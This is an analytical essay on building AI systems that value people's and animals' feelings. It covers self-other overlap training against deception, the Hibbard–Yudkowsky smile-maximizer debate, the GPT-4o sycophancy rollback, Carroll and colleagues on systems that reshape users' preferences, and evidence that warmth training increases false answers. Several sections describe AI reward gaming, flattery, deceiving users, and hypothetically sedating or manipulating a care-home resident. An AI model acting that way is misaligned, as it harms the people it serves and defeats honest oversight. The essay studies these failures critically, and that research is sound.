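Without that bonus, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability q does better by cooperating when

5λ > 1 + q.

For the agent to cooperate, λ must exceed 0.4 if the partner is certain to cooperate and 0.2 if the partner is certain to defect. The threshold is lower with a defector because the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, whereas with a cooperator the agent loses 2 and the partner gains 3. The formula counts the partner's points however the partner behaves, so it rewards kindness even to a partner who exploits the agent.

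In the simulations, caring about a partner made cooperation more likely but let selfish agents exploit those that cared. When both agents had the same λ, both cooperated in about 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4 and 83% at 0.5. In a separate comparison, two selfish agents never both cooperated, whether or not they learned to predict each other. Two agents with λ = 0.6 and the same ability to predict both cooperated 95% of the time. But when one of them met a selfish agent, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it finished almost 5 points behind per round, nearly the largest gap possible. It could learn that its partner was selfish, but it couldn't lower its λ in response.

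Planning further ahead helped only if the partner would respond. At λ = 0.3, agents cooperated 47% of the time with a partner that copied their previous move. When they planned two moves ahead instead of one, this rose to 95%, because they could predict that defecting now would leave them worse off later. Between two empathic agents, extra planning slightly reduced cooperation when λ was 0.4 or less.

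These results matter for Sotala's proposal because they show that an agent can predict its partner without gaining any reason to help. The researchers could add concern with a single number because the game specifies exactly what every outcome is worth to each player. The assistant doesn't have this information about the resident. The agents also had only two actions and couldn't change what their partners wanted or drug them, so the experiment can't show whether concern would stay safe in a system that could.

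### Making "self" and "other" look alike

Self-other overlap training applies an idea close to Millidge's to language models. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, give a model pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about someone else. They then adjust the model to make its internal activity more alike for the two. In simplified form, the training penalty is

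‖A_self − A_other‖²,

where A is a list of numbers that records the activity for each prompt. The hope is that a model that represents others much as it represents itself will be less inclined to deceive them.

In the researchers' main test, a burglar named Bob wants to steal an expensive object but doesn't know which of two rooms it is in. The other room holds a cheap object. The model owns the expensive object and has to point Bob to a room. The researchers count its answer as deceptive if it sends him to the cheap object. Training reduced deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2% in a model with seven billion parameters, and from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7% in two larger ones. The models' general abilities declined little or not at all.

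This simple method produced large changes, but in honesty towards a thief, and a caring person might well lie to him. Nobody in the test has a feeling that the model could respond to. The model may also have confused Bob's goal with its own, and named the room it would choose if it wanted the expensive object. The assistant needs to distinguish itself from the resident in some ways in any case, because it has to know which of them is in pain and which wants the afternoon alone. If later training rewards the model for telling the two apart, Byrnes's argument about tofu and feta suggests that the overlap will fade.

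## What happens when the feeling becomes the goal

A more direct way to make people's feelings matter to a machine is to reward it whenever people look or sound happy. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed this for machines far more intelligent than their makers. He distrusted fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a brilliant machine could look for loopholes in them. Instead, he wanted machines to feel unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned ability into more complex machines as an innate value, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

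Hibbard's machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and would value those too. He warned against reducing all this to a single number. If three people have happiness levels of 8, 6 and 1, the average is 5, and the death of the third person raises it to 7. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives most of her energy to the one who needs it.

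### The tiny smiling faces

In his essay *Magical Categories*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that a machine built to seek smiles might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. If the training photographs show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, the machine could fit them all with a rule that counts only smiling people, or with one that also counts a smiley face the size of a molecule. The photographs can't show which rule the engineers had in mind, because none contains a molecular smiley face. While the machine was weak, it would seem to work under either rule, since it could get smiles only by pleasing people.

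Yudkowsky compares this with a story, which he says may not be true, about army researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network passed its tests but failed in use. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

Hibbard (2006) replied on a mailing list that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do and "will certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory, because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a picture from a face.

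Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that a machine doesn't review its code and reject it if the result seems foolish. "The AI is the code," he wrote. If its reward covers tiny faces, the machine can recognize that they aren't people, predict that its makers would be horrified, and make them anyway. Similarly, the resident's assistant could correctly classify a smile as mere politeness and still try to produce more like it if its reward counted polite smiles.

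Hibbard had already revised his design in 2004. The machine would keep updating its idea of human happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognised would reinforce that idea. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, because the machine could mass-produce things that by its own standards resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

Loosemore (2014) also defends Hibbard, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to an AI that is supposed to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a drip. Loosemore suggests adding code that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. He also argues that an intelligent system would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and would take its programmers' horror as a sign that it had. He calls the assumption that it would carry on regardless the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".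 He thinks no coherent system could hold that doctrine and also know its own limits.

Yudkowsky had considered checks like this and replied that a machine that valued its programmers' approval might rewire their brains to get it. Loosemore found this odd, because a machine that has to ask its programmers before it acts can't rewire their brains first.

Loosemore is right about a machine that has to ask first, but the designer must build in that rule, and Hibbard's reward doesn't include it. The argument from fallibility also depends on the machine's aim. If the machine is trying to do what the programmers meant, their horror is evidence that it has misunderstood them, but if it is trying to produce smiles, their horror isn't evidence that it has miscounted the smiles.

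### What language models settle

Today's language models can tell a smiling woman from a smiley face, and they can explain why drugging everyone isn't what people mean by making them happy. Hibbard was therefore right that recognition would improve, and a machine with only a crude idea of a smile now looks much less likely. Engineers can also write better rewards than they could in 2001. For example, they could use a model to assess whether a whole scene shows a person doing well, instead of just checking whether she is smiling.

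But a model's ability to draw a distinction doesn't determine what further training will make it do. A model can describe flattery accurately and still flatter people if its training rewarded flattery. Good behaviour so far isn't strong evidence for either side, because Yudkowsky also expected such systems to behave well until they had the power to get their reward in other ways. That makes his prediction hard to test safely. The more useful evidence comes from smaller failures, in which a system raises a measure of satisfaction without doing the person any good.

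### Changing the sign

If the assistant's reward depends on the brightness that its camera registers, it can increase its reward by doing anything that raises the reading. It could ask the resident to smile for a photograph every ten minutes, or turn the camera towards a portrait of her laughing grandchildren. Better software would reject the portrait but still accept the posed smile, because the resident is really smiling. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful enough machine would wire people's faces into permanent smiles, even if it classified smiles exactly as Hibbard would.

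The systems trained on faces mostly drove cartoon buses or played simple games, so they had few ways to tamper with an expression. The best evidence of a sign no longer matching what it stands for comes from ratings instead. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

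Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the model because of the good results with users.

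This case doesn't show how much harm the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did by themselves, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The ratings were also judgements rather than feelings. People can approve of an answer that makes them feel worse, as they may when a chatbot agrees that they have every right to be furious. A system rewarded for pleasant feelings might have learned to calm those users down, but it would still have been rewarded for flattering others.

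### Changing the person

In an exchange quoted by Hibbard (2003), Yudkowsky pointed out that giving people a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy a machine that valued happy faces and voices. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions, and would learn that happiness goes with family life, freedom and meaningful work, and misery with drug addiction. He added that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that this has never given him the idea of drugging her.

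This is a good answer for existing drugs, because addiction makes people miserable. But the same predictions would count in favour of a drug that kept people happy for life. Hibbard's marriage is also a weak test, because he presumably cares about many things besides the sound of his wife's voice, including what she would think of a husband who drugged her.

A system can also change a person without chemicals, by lowering her expectations. The earlier illustrative weights for momentary happiness were 0.2 for what someone expects and 0.6 for how far the outcome exceeds it. If a visit is worth 10 and the resident expects that, it adds 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 2 to her happiness when the friend arrives. If she expects nothing, it adds 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. An assistant scored on her facial expression at the door would therefore do best by keeping every visit secret, and she would lose the pleasure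 of looking forward to them. Over the years, it might score even higher by teaching her to expect very little from anyone.

Carroll and colleagues provide a formal way to describe systems that influence the values they are scored by. Alongside the state of the world, s, their model includes the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action, a, can change both, with probabilities

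T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same visit can be bad for the resident as she is in January and good for her as she is in March. If the system tries to please whichever version of her exists at each moment, it maximises

E[Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time objective. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks optimize something close to it, and so do agents trained with TAMER, the button-press method. Because θₜ appears inside the sum, the system can raise its total by improving her afternoon or by changing θ so that she rates the same afternoon higher.

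They prove that a far-sighted system will change her in a simple class of cases, where the person has two possible cognitive states and can't go back once the system has moved her into the second. If the best average reward in the second state is higher than any she could have in the first, every optimal policy over a long enough period moves her. Suppose the resident's contentment averages 3 points a day now and would average 4 if she stopped caring about her family history. If talking her out of it causes 50 points of distress, the added contentment makes up for that in 50 days, and the total is 315 points ahead after a year.

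Carroll and colleagues decide what counts as influence by comparing the person with how she would have developed if the system had done nothing. If the resident would have grown fonder of company by spring anyway, that change doesn't count as the assistant's influence, even if the assistant was there when it happened. The eight objectives they compare differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
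|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Hers at the end | Rewards anything that wins her over by then |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Holds her to old wishes and can make her miserable |
| Natural shifts | Hers as it would have developed without the system | Can't help her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
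| Myopic | Hers now, ignoring the future | Misses later harm |
| Privileged | One version that the designer selects | Somebody has to select it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version she could become | Often permits only inaction |

An example adapted from Derek Parfit shows why it isn't enough to hold people to their original wishes. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial wishes pushes him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it (−10 a day), but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved. An assistant that paid attention to his feelings would at least notice that something had gone wrong.

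These results concern the highest-scoring policy in small mathematical examples, and a real system may never find it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that people who use a chatbot for a long time gradually come to see their own personality as closer to the chatbot's, mostly without noticing. This is some evidence that chatbots change the people who use them, but not that any reward function encouraged the change.

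### Changing what the person believes

Because people's feelings depend on what they believe, a system can often cheer someone up more easily with a falsehood than by improving anything. If the resident asks whether her chapter is any good, praise is easy to give, while a truthful list of its faults might ruin her evening. An assistant whose goal was to make her happy would need a reason to be honest, such as the risk that she would find out it had lied.

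An experiment on five language models suggests that a comforting manner and false comfort tend to occur together. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations with people, instructing it to make the replies warmer but keep the facts the same. They then trained each model to imitate the warm replies and compared it with its original version on questions with known answers.

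| Test | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models made errors on between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the test. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the researchers found that warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question.

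The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "I think the Earth is flat", and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. Anger and happiness alone made no clear difference. The resident would therefore be most likely to hear something false when she was sad and mistaken, which is also when a false belief might harm her most.

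The warm models hadn't simply become less able. They did about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these did about as well as the original models or better. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they tried this on two models, and the cold versions made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in about 90% of comparisons. With GPT-4o added, the figure was 79%. The comparison is imperfect because the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

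The models in this experiment only imitated warm text and got no reward for users' feelings or ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues don't know why accuracy fell, but they suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so models may learn the two habits together. If so, a model could learn to tell comforting falsehoods even when users' happiness isn't the goal, and rewarding happiness would add a further incentive. The hotel-booking system LUSTER is closer to that case, since one version trained only on simulated users' emotions may have pleased them with invented details.

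The effect might be smaller in real products, because companies use more elaborate training and few people may express sadness and ask a factual question in the same message. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that models might learn from examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, and their results don't rule this out.

### Relief now, cost later

A system scored on how people feel today will ignore harm that arrives after the scoring stops. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which gets more attention at first but makes people lose trust in the recommendations. In their example, a system chooses clickbait every time if it plans only one step ahead, but not if it plans further.

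Suppose the assistant chats with the resident every evening instead of encouraging her to ring a friend. Each chat lifts her mood by 2 points that evening but lowers it by 0.1 on every later evening, because her friendships weaken a little. If the assistant counts only the effects over the next week, each chat gains 2 points and loses 0.7, so it chats every night. By the 21st evening, the accumulated losses cancel that evening's gain, and over a year of nightly chats she is about 5,900 points worse off.

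Longer planning solves this problem, but it also gives a system time to change the person and then benefit from the change. For example, the system benefits from Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories only after several steps. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that no planning period is safe in general.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week were less lonely after each session, and significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. But loneliness fell in the control group too, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. The analysis also left out everyone who missed a day.

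A longer trial looked for harms. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in one of nine ways for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The nine ways combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (whatever the person liked, personal or impersonal). A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that participants received $100 and that the researchers had registered their questions about voice and topic in advance.

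At the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. There was no group without a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain either change. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. Of these three outcomes, dependence was the most strongly linked to daily use.

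That doesn't show that heavy use made people lonely, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the time spent with it, and someone whose month was going badly might have talked to it more. The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause, but their results were mixed. With daily use held constant, both voices left people a little less lonely and less dependent than typing did, but these advantages faded among heavier users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones.

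Both studies measured feelings with questionnaires, but neither trained a system on them. They show what can happen to people who use chatbots, but not how a chatbot would behave if it were rewarded for their relief. The usage times give a hint, since people spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with typing. A developer who rewarded time spent would have chosen the expressive voice over typing, regardless of its effect on friendships.

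Later research has examined flattery more closely. Denton and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and others, which found that flattering AI made people less inclined to accept responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. They also cite work by Ibrahim and others, which found that flattering AI made dealing with people feel like more effort over time, and a study by Lennart Luettgau and others, in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. Denton and colleagues conclude that developers should train on longer-term evidence of wellbeing instead of momentary approval. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said the withdrawn update had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

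Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but people can be satisfied for years with something that is bad for them. Denton and colleagues point out that recommendation platforms have already moved from counting clicks to counting how many users stayed. That count includes users who stay because they are addicted. Long-term effects are also slow to measure and hard to trace to any one chatbot behavior, so a developer who waits to measure them will usually have released several new models by then.

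### People who perform their feelings

In all of these failures, the system manipulates people. People can also manipulate the system once they know it acts on their expressions. If the resident notices that the assistant cuts her physiotherapy exercises short whenever she grimaces, she may start to grimace earlier.

This makes her expressions less informative. Suppose she really dislikes 30% of her activities, and that she frowns during 60% of those and 10% of the rest. A frown then means dislike with a probability of

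0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 72%.

Now suppose that, whenever she wouldn't naturally have frowned, she puts on a frown half the time to see what it will get her. She then frowns during 80% of the activities she dislikes and 55% of the rest, and the probability falls to

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.385) = 38%.

A frown now gives the assistant very little information, and an assistant that still relied on the old figures would cancel many activities she enjoys. Acted expressions can also be easier for software to classify, as they were among the museum visitors in the Mario study, so a system can appear to read people better just when they have begun to act for it.

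Performing can also mean hiding a feeling. The resident might look cheerful in front of the camera because she is afraid that the assistant will report her low mood to her daughter. In a shared house, the person who exaggerates their discomfort most convincingly may get to choose the temperature, while someone who is just as cold but doesn't show it gets no say. People who have to control their expressions at home are also worse off for it, even if the assistant never makes a mistake.

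The resident may put on a frown to say "stop" because it is quicker than speaking, without meaning to deceive. The assistant should then treat the frown as a request, not as evidence of what she feels. But it is difficult to tell whether a frown is a request or an expression of feeling. A system that responds to a signal gives people a reason to send it, even if producing smiles isn't the system's goal.

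### When evidence becomes a target again

Designers can remove an assistant's incentive to fake smiles by having it treat feelings as evidence of what is good for someone. Suppose the resident looks bright on 80% of the afternoons that are good for her and 20% of those that aren't, and the assistant initially considers both kinds equally likely. If she looks bright, the probability of a good afternoon rises to 80%. Now suppose the assistant has put a sedative in her tea that makes her look bright 95% of the time, however the afternoon is going. Her smile is then equally likely on either kind of afternoon, so the probability stays at 50% and the assistant has no reason to cause the smile.

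The protection depends on the assistant's model of where smiles come from. Suppose that model doesn't include the effect of sedatives on smiling. The assistant sees a bright face on 95% of sedated afternoons, but its model predicts only 80% even if every one of those afternoons is good for her. The best fit available is that they are all good for her, so the assistant will keep sedating her. It will be trying to serve her welfare, but it will behave just like a machine whose goal is smiles.

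Yudkowsky's argument about photographs therefore also applies to this design. An assistant that learned about smiles from ordinary households would have seen few caused by a machine, so its data couldn't show what such smiles are worth. It may also miss subtler facts, such as that the resident is pleased only because she believed a compliment, or that she is content because she has come to expect so little.

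A powerful planner will also tend to find such gaps. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that are all equally good for the resident, and its estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan it ranks highest will typically look more than 3 points better than it is. Comparing more plans makes this worse, because the winner is increasingly likely to be the plan the model is most wrong about.

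A correct model gives no protection if the designer has defined welfare as the feeling itself. The assistant still gains nothing by faking a smile, because its goal is the pleasure behind a real one. But by this definition, the best thing it could give the resident would be a drug that kept her truly blissful for the rest of her life. The bliss that worries Byrnes and life in the tank of Nozick's thought experiment would also count as welfare, since the feelings are real.

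A hedonist can object to actual sedatives because they dull people's pleasures and damage their health. But if a drug made people feel good without these harms, the hedonist would have to accept its use or admit that something besides feeling matters. A designer who is unsure which theory is right has a reason not to build hedonism into the assistant, since it might act on the theory long before the question is settled. On most of the other theories, the assistant should not drug the resident's tea, if only because she wants a clear head to finish her book.

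## Beings who cannot report, and comparing feelings between individuals

The resident can object if the assistant misreads her. But suppose her sister, who has advanced dementia and no longer speaks, moves in, and a grandson leaves his pet rat with them. Neither the sister nor the rat can state a preference, so the assistant has to rely on what it observes. Vets, nurses and animal researchers have faced this problem for decades and have found ways to check their judgments about feelings without asking.

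### Pain in a rat's face

A grimace scale scores pain from specific changes in an animal's face. In *The Rat Grimace Scale*, Sotocinal, Sorge and colleagues (2011) found four such changes in rats: the eyes narrow or close, the nose and cheeks flatten, the ears curl and point outwards, and the whiskers bunch forward. A scorer gives each change 0, 1 or 2.

The researchers filmed rats before and after an injection that inflames a paw, and scorers judged still photographs without knowing which were from before the injection and which were from after. They classified 81.6% correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. Some of the judgments counted as errors may have been correct, because the researchers assumed that every injected rat was in pain. If an injected rat was comfortable at that moment, a scorer who judged it pain-free was marked wrong.

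Two further results support the scale. Scores rose after injuries that would hurt a person and returned to normal as the rats recovered. Morphine lowered the scores, and larger doses lowered them more. Drowsiness would not explain this drop, because drowsy animals close their eyes, which would have raised the score.

A facial pain scale made for one species can mislead when used on another. A mouse's nose and cheeks bulge when it is in pain, while a rat's do so when it is comfortable, so anyone who used the mouse scale on the grandson's rat would read those features backwards. According to *From facial expressions to algorithms*, expressions of pain can also overlap with those of sleep, grooming and illness, and ear notching produced a grimace in rabbits but not in mice.

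A relaxed face is weak evidence that pain has gone. *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents* reports that grimaces often fade within about 48 hours, before the underlying pain does. If the rat hurts its foot on Monday, the assistant can learn something from its face that evening but much less by Thursday.

### What pigs' calls reveal

Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter*, collected 7,414 calls that five research groups had recorded from 411 pigs in 19 kinds of situation. Calls from good situations were shorter and fluctuated less in loudness than calls from bad ones. A neural network that analysed images of the sounds correctly classified 91.5% of calls as positive or negative. A simpler method based on four measurements classified 61.7% correctly, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

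About 69% of the calls came from negative situations, so a program that labeled every call "negative" would have scored 69%, compared with the network's 91.5%. The researchers also split the calls at random, so the network may have been tested on pigs whose calls were also used in training, and they kept whichever version did best on the test calls. They recommend testing any such system on outside recordings.

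The researchers labeled the pigs' feelings solely by "intuitive inference" about each situation. They counted isolation, fights and restraint as negative because pigs avoid these situations and because they would threaten survival or reproduction in the wild. They counted nursing, huddling and reunions as positive. This is a reasonable way to label thousands of calls, but if a pig was glad to be alone, the network was still trained to classify its calls as negative. Briefer and colleagues suggest that combining about ten calls could bring the accuracy of simple classification close to 100%. As with averaging faces, this would remove random errors but would not correct wrong labels.

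Human listeners are not clearly better at judging emotions from animals' calls. *Dark Triad Traits Affect the Perception of Emotions in Animal Calls* found that listeners' personalities influenced the emotions they heard in piglets' calls.

### Expecting the worst

Faces and calls mostly reveal reactions to the present moment. Judgement bias tests try to measure a longer-lasting mood through an animal's expectations. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* describes the original version, by Harding and colleagues. Rats learned to press a lever for a reward when they heard one tone, and not to press it when they heard another, because pressing then set off an unpleasant noise. The experimenters then played a tone between the two. Rats that pressed seemed to expect the reward. Rats that had been living in unpredictable conditions behaved more pessimistically than the others.

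Researchers treat pessimism in animals as a sign of low mood because the two are linked in people. Anxious and depressed people expect more punishment or less reward than healthy people do, and when people took a version of the test, their choices correlated with how they said they felt. The animal test therefore depends on human verbal reports.

Another check is to give animals drugs known to change human moods. Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, combined results from 20 articles on rats, pigs, sheep, chickens and dogs. Across all tones and other cues, the drugs shifted judgements in the expected direction by 0.24 standard deviations, but the shift was not statistically significant. It was 0.39, and significant, when the researchers used only the ambiguous cue that had produced the largest effect for each drug. They had theoretical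 reasons to expect an effect at ambiguous cues, but selecting the cue with the largest effect tends to exaggerate the result. Antidepressants that act on the adrenaline system made animals more pessimistic, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

We can't infer much about one animal from a shift of 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen animal from the better-mood group would look more optimistic than one from the worse-mood group only about 61% of the time. Studies that change animals' living conditions instead of giving them drugs also find small effects on average. Temperament also complicates the results. *Balancing consistency and flexibility* found stable differences in optimism between rats, which didn't change when researchers played them pleasant or unpleasant rat calls. The assistant could spend weeks training the grandson's rat and learn only that it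 is pessimistic by temperament.

### What an animal will work for

A preference test lets the animal choose. In *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) offered pairs of drinks to six macaques and eleven mice, and combined the choices into a score for each drink. The scores run from 0 to 1 and add up to 1, so they show how strongly the animals preferred each drink as well as its rank. The method closely resembles the Bradley-Terry formula used to train language models. The researchers also tested the method on people, using pictures that other people had already rated for pleasantness, so that they could compare choices with reported feelings.

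A choice test may also fail to show what an animal prefers. Pfefferle and colleagues describe mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. When the drinks were at opposite ends of a T-shaped maze, the mice visited both ends equally often and hardly drank. An observer who saw only the maze results would have concluded that the mice had no preference.

Researchers can measure the strength of an animal's preference by making the animal work for what it wants. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains, using reasoning from economics, that as the required effort rises, animals give up luxuries but go on working for necessities. In *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?*, turkeys had to push through increasingly heavy doors to reach different floor coverings, and the researchers compared the weights they would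 push for each covering with the weights they would push for food. But *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* notes that an animal in a dull cage may enjoy the work itself, such as pressing a lever.

These tests measure revealed preferences, which can mislead. The research on dopamine showed that an animal can work hard for something it doesn't enjoy. It may also choose something that harms it later. The best check is agreement between measures that could go wrong for different reasons. If the rat avoids its wheel, grimaces after using it and returns to it once it has had a painkiller, the three observations together are much stronger evidence of pain than any one alone. Less evidence is available for feelings such as grief. *Emotional pain in non-human mammals* reports that researchers have no established, accurate way to identify emotional pain in animals.

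### Pain scales for people who cannot speak

Carers of people with advanced dementia often use a scale called PAINAD. It has five items: breathing, distressed sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be comforted. Each scores from 0 to 2, for a total between 0 and 10. A person who breathes heavily (1), moans now and then (1), grimaces (2), is tense (1) and settles when someone holds their hand (1) scores 6.

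Because dementia takes away speech gradually, researchers can test such scales by comparing the scores with self-reports from people who can still describe their pain. *Development and Validation of a Short Version (PAIC6)* reports that PAINAD agrees well with these self-reports. It is an assumption that the scale works equally well for people who can no longer speak.

*Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* reviewed twelve studies of PAINAD. Different raters agreed closely, with reliability between 0.79 and 0.94, and correlations with related measures ranged from 0.48 to 0.88. But there was too little evidence that the scale works across cultures or responds properly when a person's pain changes. In *Pain Assessment in Dementia*, McLennan, Winters and colleagues (2025) found 26 observational scales for dementia and judged most of the studies behind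 them low quality. Raters can also agree because they all make the same mistake. If the sister has always breathed heavily because of a lung disease, every nurse will give her the same undeserved point. So it helps if the person scoring her knows her, as *Pain Assessment for Individuals with Advanced Dementia in Care Homes* emphasises.

A similar scale for children, FLACC, is named after its five items: face, legs, activity, cry and consolability. *Detection and assessment of postoperative pain in children with cognitive impairment* reports that raters agreed acceptably on face, cry and consolability, but poorly on legs and activity. A child with a movement disorder may kick or stiffen without being in pain. A revised version of the scale adds descriptions of tremors, spasms and jerky movements. FLACC measures distress along with pain, so a frightened child can get the same score as one in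 pain.

Newborns have never been able to report their feelings, so researchers can't check a pain scale against a baby's own earlier reports. *Multicentre, randomised controlled trial to investigate the effects of parental touch* describes a plan to use two measures when babies have their heels pricked for blood tests. One is a score that combines behaviour, bodily signs and the baby's circumstances, and the other is a pattern of brain activity that earlier studies had linked to painful stimuli. The researchers also planned to record each baby's response to a harmless imitation of the heel prick. If the pattern appears only after the real prick, it isn't just a response to being touched. They acknowledge that the pattern doesn't capture every aspect of the baby's pain.

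### Animals in value learning

Most proposals for value learning consider only human values. In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021), Soenke Ziesche argued that excluding animals is unjustified discrimination based on species. He divided the task into extracting animals' values and then aggregating them. Grimace scales, calls and choice tests could help extract these values because they don't require the animal to use language.

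Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. In 2023, Adrià Moret proposed a more ambitious version, in which the AI would take direct account of all sentient beings, including animals and any future digital minds that can feel. His main reason is that a superintelligence that served only humans might cause other sentient beings to suffer on an astronomical scale.

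If animals are not included directly, their treatment depends on whether well-informed people would care about them. Perhaps they would, but that is a prediction about human kindness, and people who know a lot about farming still disagree about it. Extrapolating the animals' own wishes is a harder problem, because although we can imagine what the resident would want if she had all the facts, a pig that understood farming well enough to have an opinion of it would be so unlike a real pig that its wishes might be poor evidence of what is good for one.

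Using feelings as evidence avoids part of this problem, since a pig can suffer from confinement without having a view about it. But feelings don't settle conflicts. A fox's relief from hunger and a rabbit's terror are both evidence about welfare, and a system that tried to reduce the terror might end up redesigning the countryside. A political objection is that people may refuse to accept a powerful system in which insects' combined feelings could outweigh their own.

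### Mistakes about who can feel

Before a learner can measure a being's feelings, it has to decide whether the being has any. A learner that looks for pain in eyebrows and voices can find it in a person but not in a crab, which has neither. The crab's score of zero therefore reflects the sensor's design as much as the crab's condition.

People also underestimate some animals' capacity for welfare, which Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) call undershooting in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*. They note that people attribute less of this capacity to cows and pigs than to cats and dogs, and less still to crabs and shrimps. People also misread animals they love. They may mistake a dog's anxiety for excitement, or find the laboured breathing of flat-faced dogs endearing. Software trained on these owners' labels would learn to record that breathing as a good sign.

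The opposite mistake is to care about something that only appears to feel. *Social drives 1* gives the example of Blake Lemoine, who tried to help LaMDA, a Google chatbot he believed was sentient. It also mentions insects, though nobody is sure which mistake people are making with them. Time and money spent on something without feelings can't go to beings that have them, but ignoring a being that can suffer may leave it in pain for its whole life. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely the being is to feel anything, how much it might feel, and how much time and money helping would take.

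Current AI systems are especially hard to judge from what they express. A language model learned to express distress from the writing of distressed people, so it can do so whether or not it feels anything. Suppose a model with feelings would write "I am suffering" in response to a certain prompt 90% of the time, and one without feelings would write it 85% of the time. If we initially thought there was a 10% chance that a model had feelings, reading those words should raise that chance only to 10.5%. Denials are equally weak evidence, since a developer can train a model to make them.

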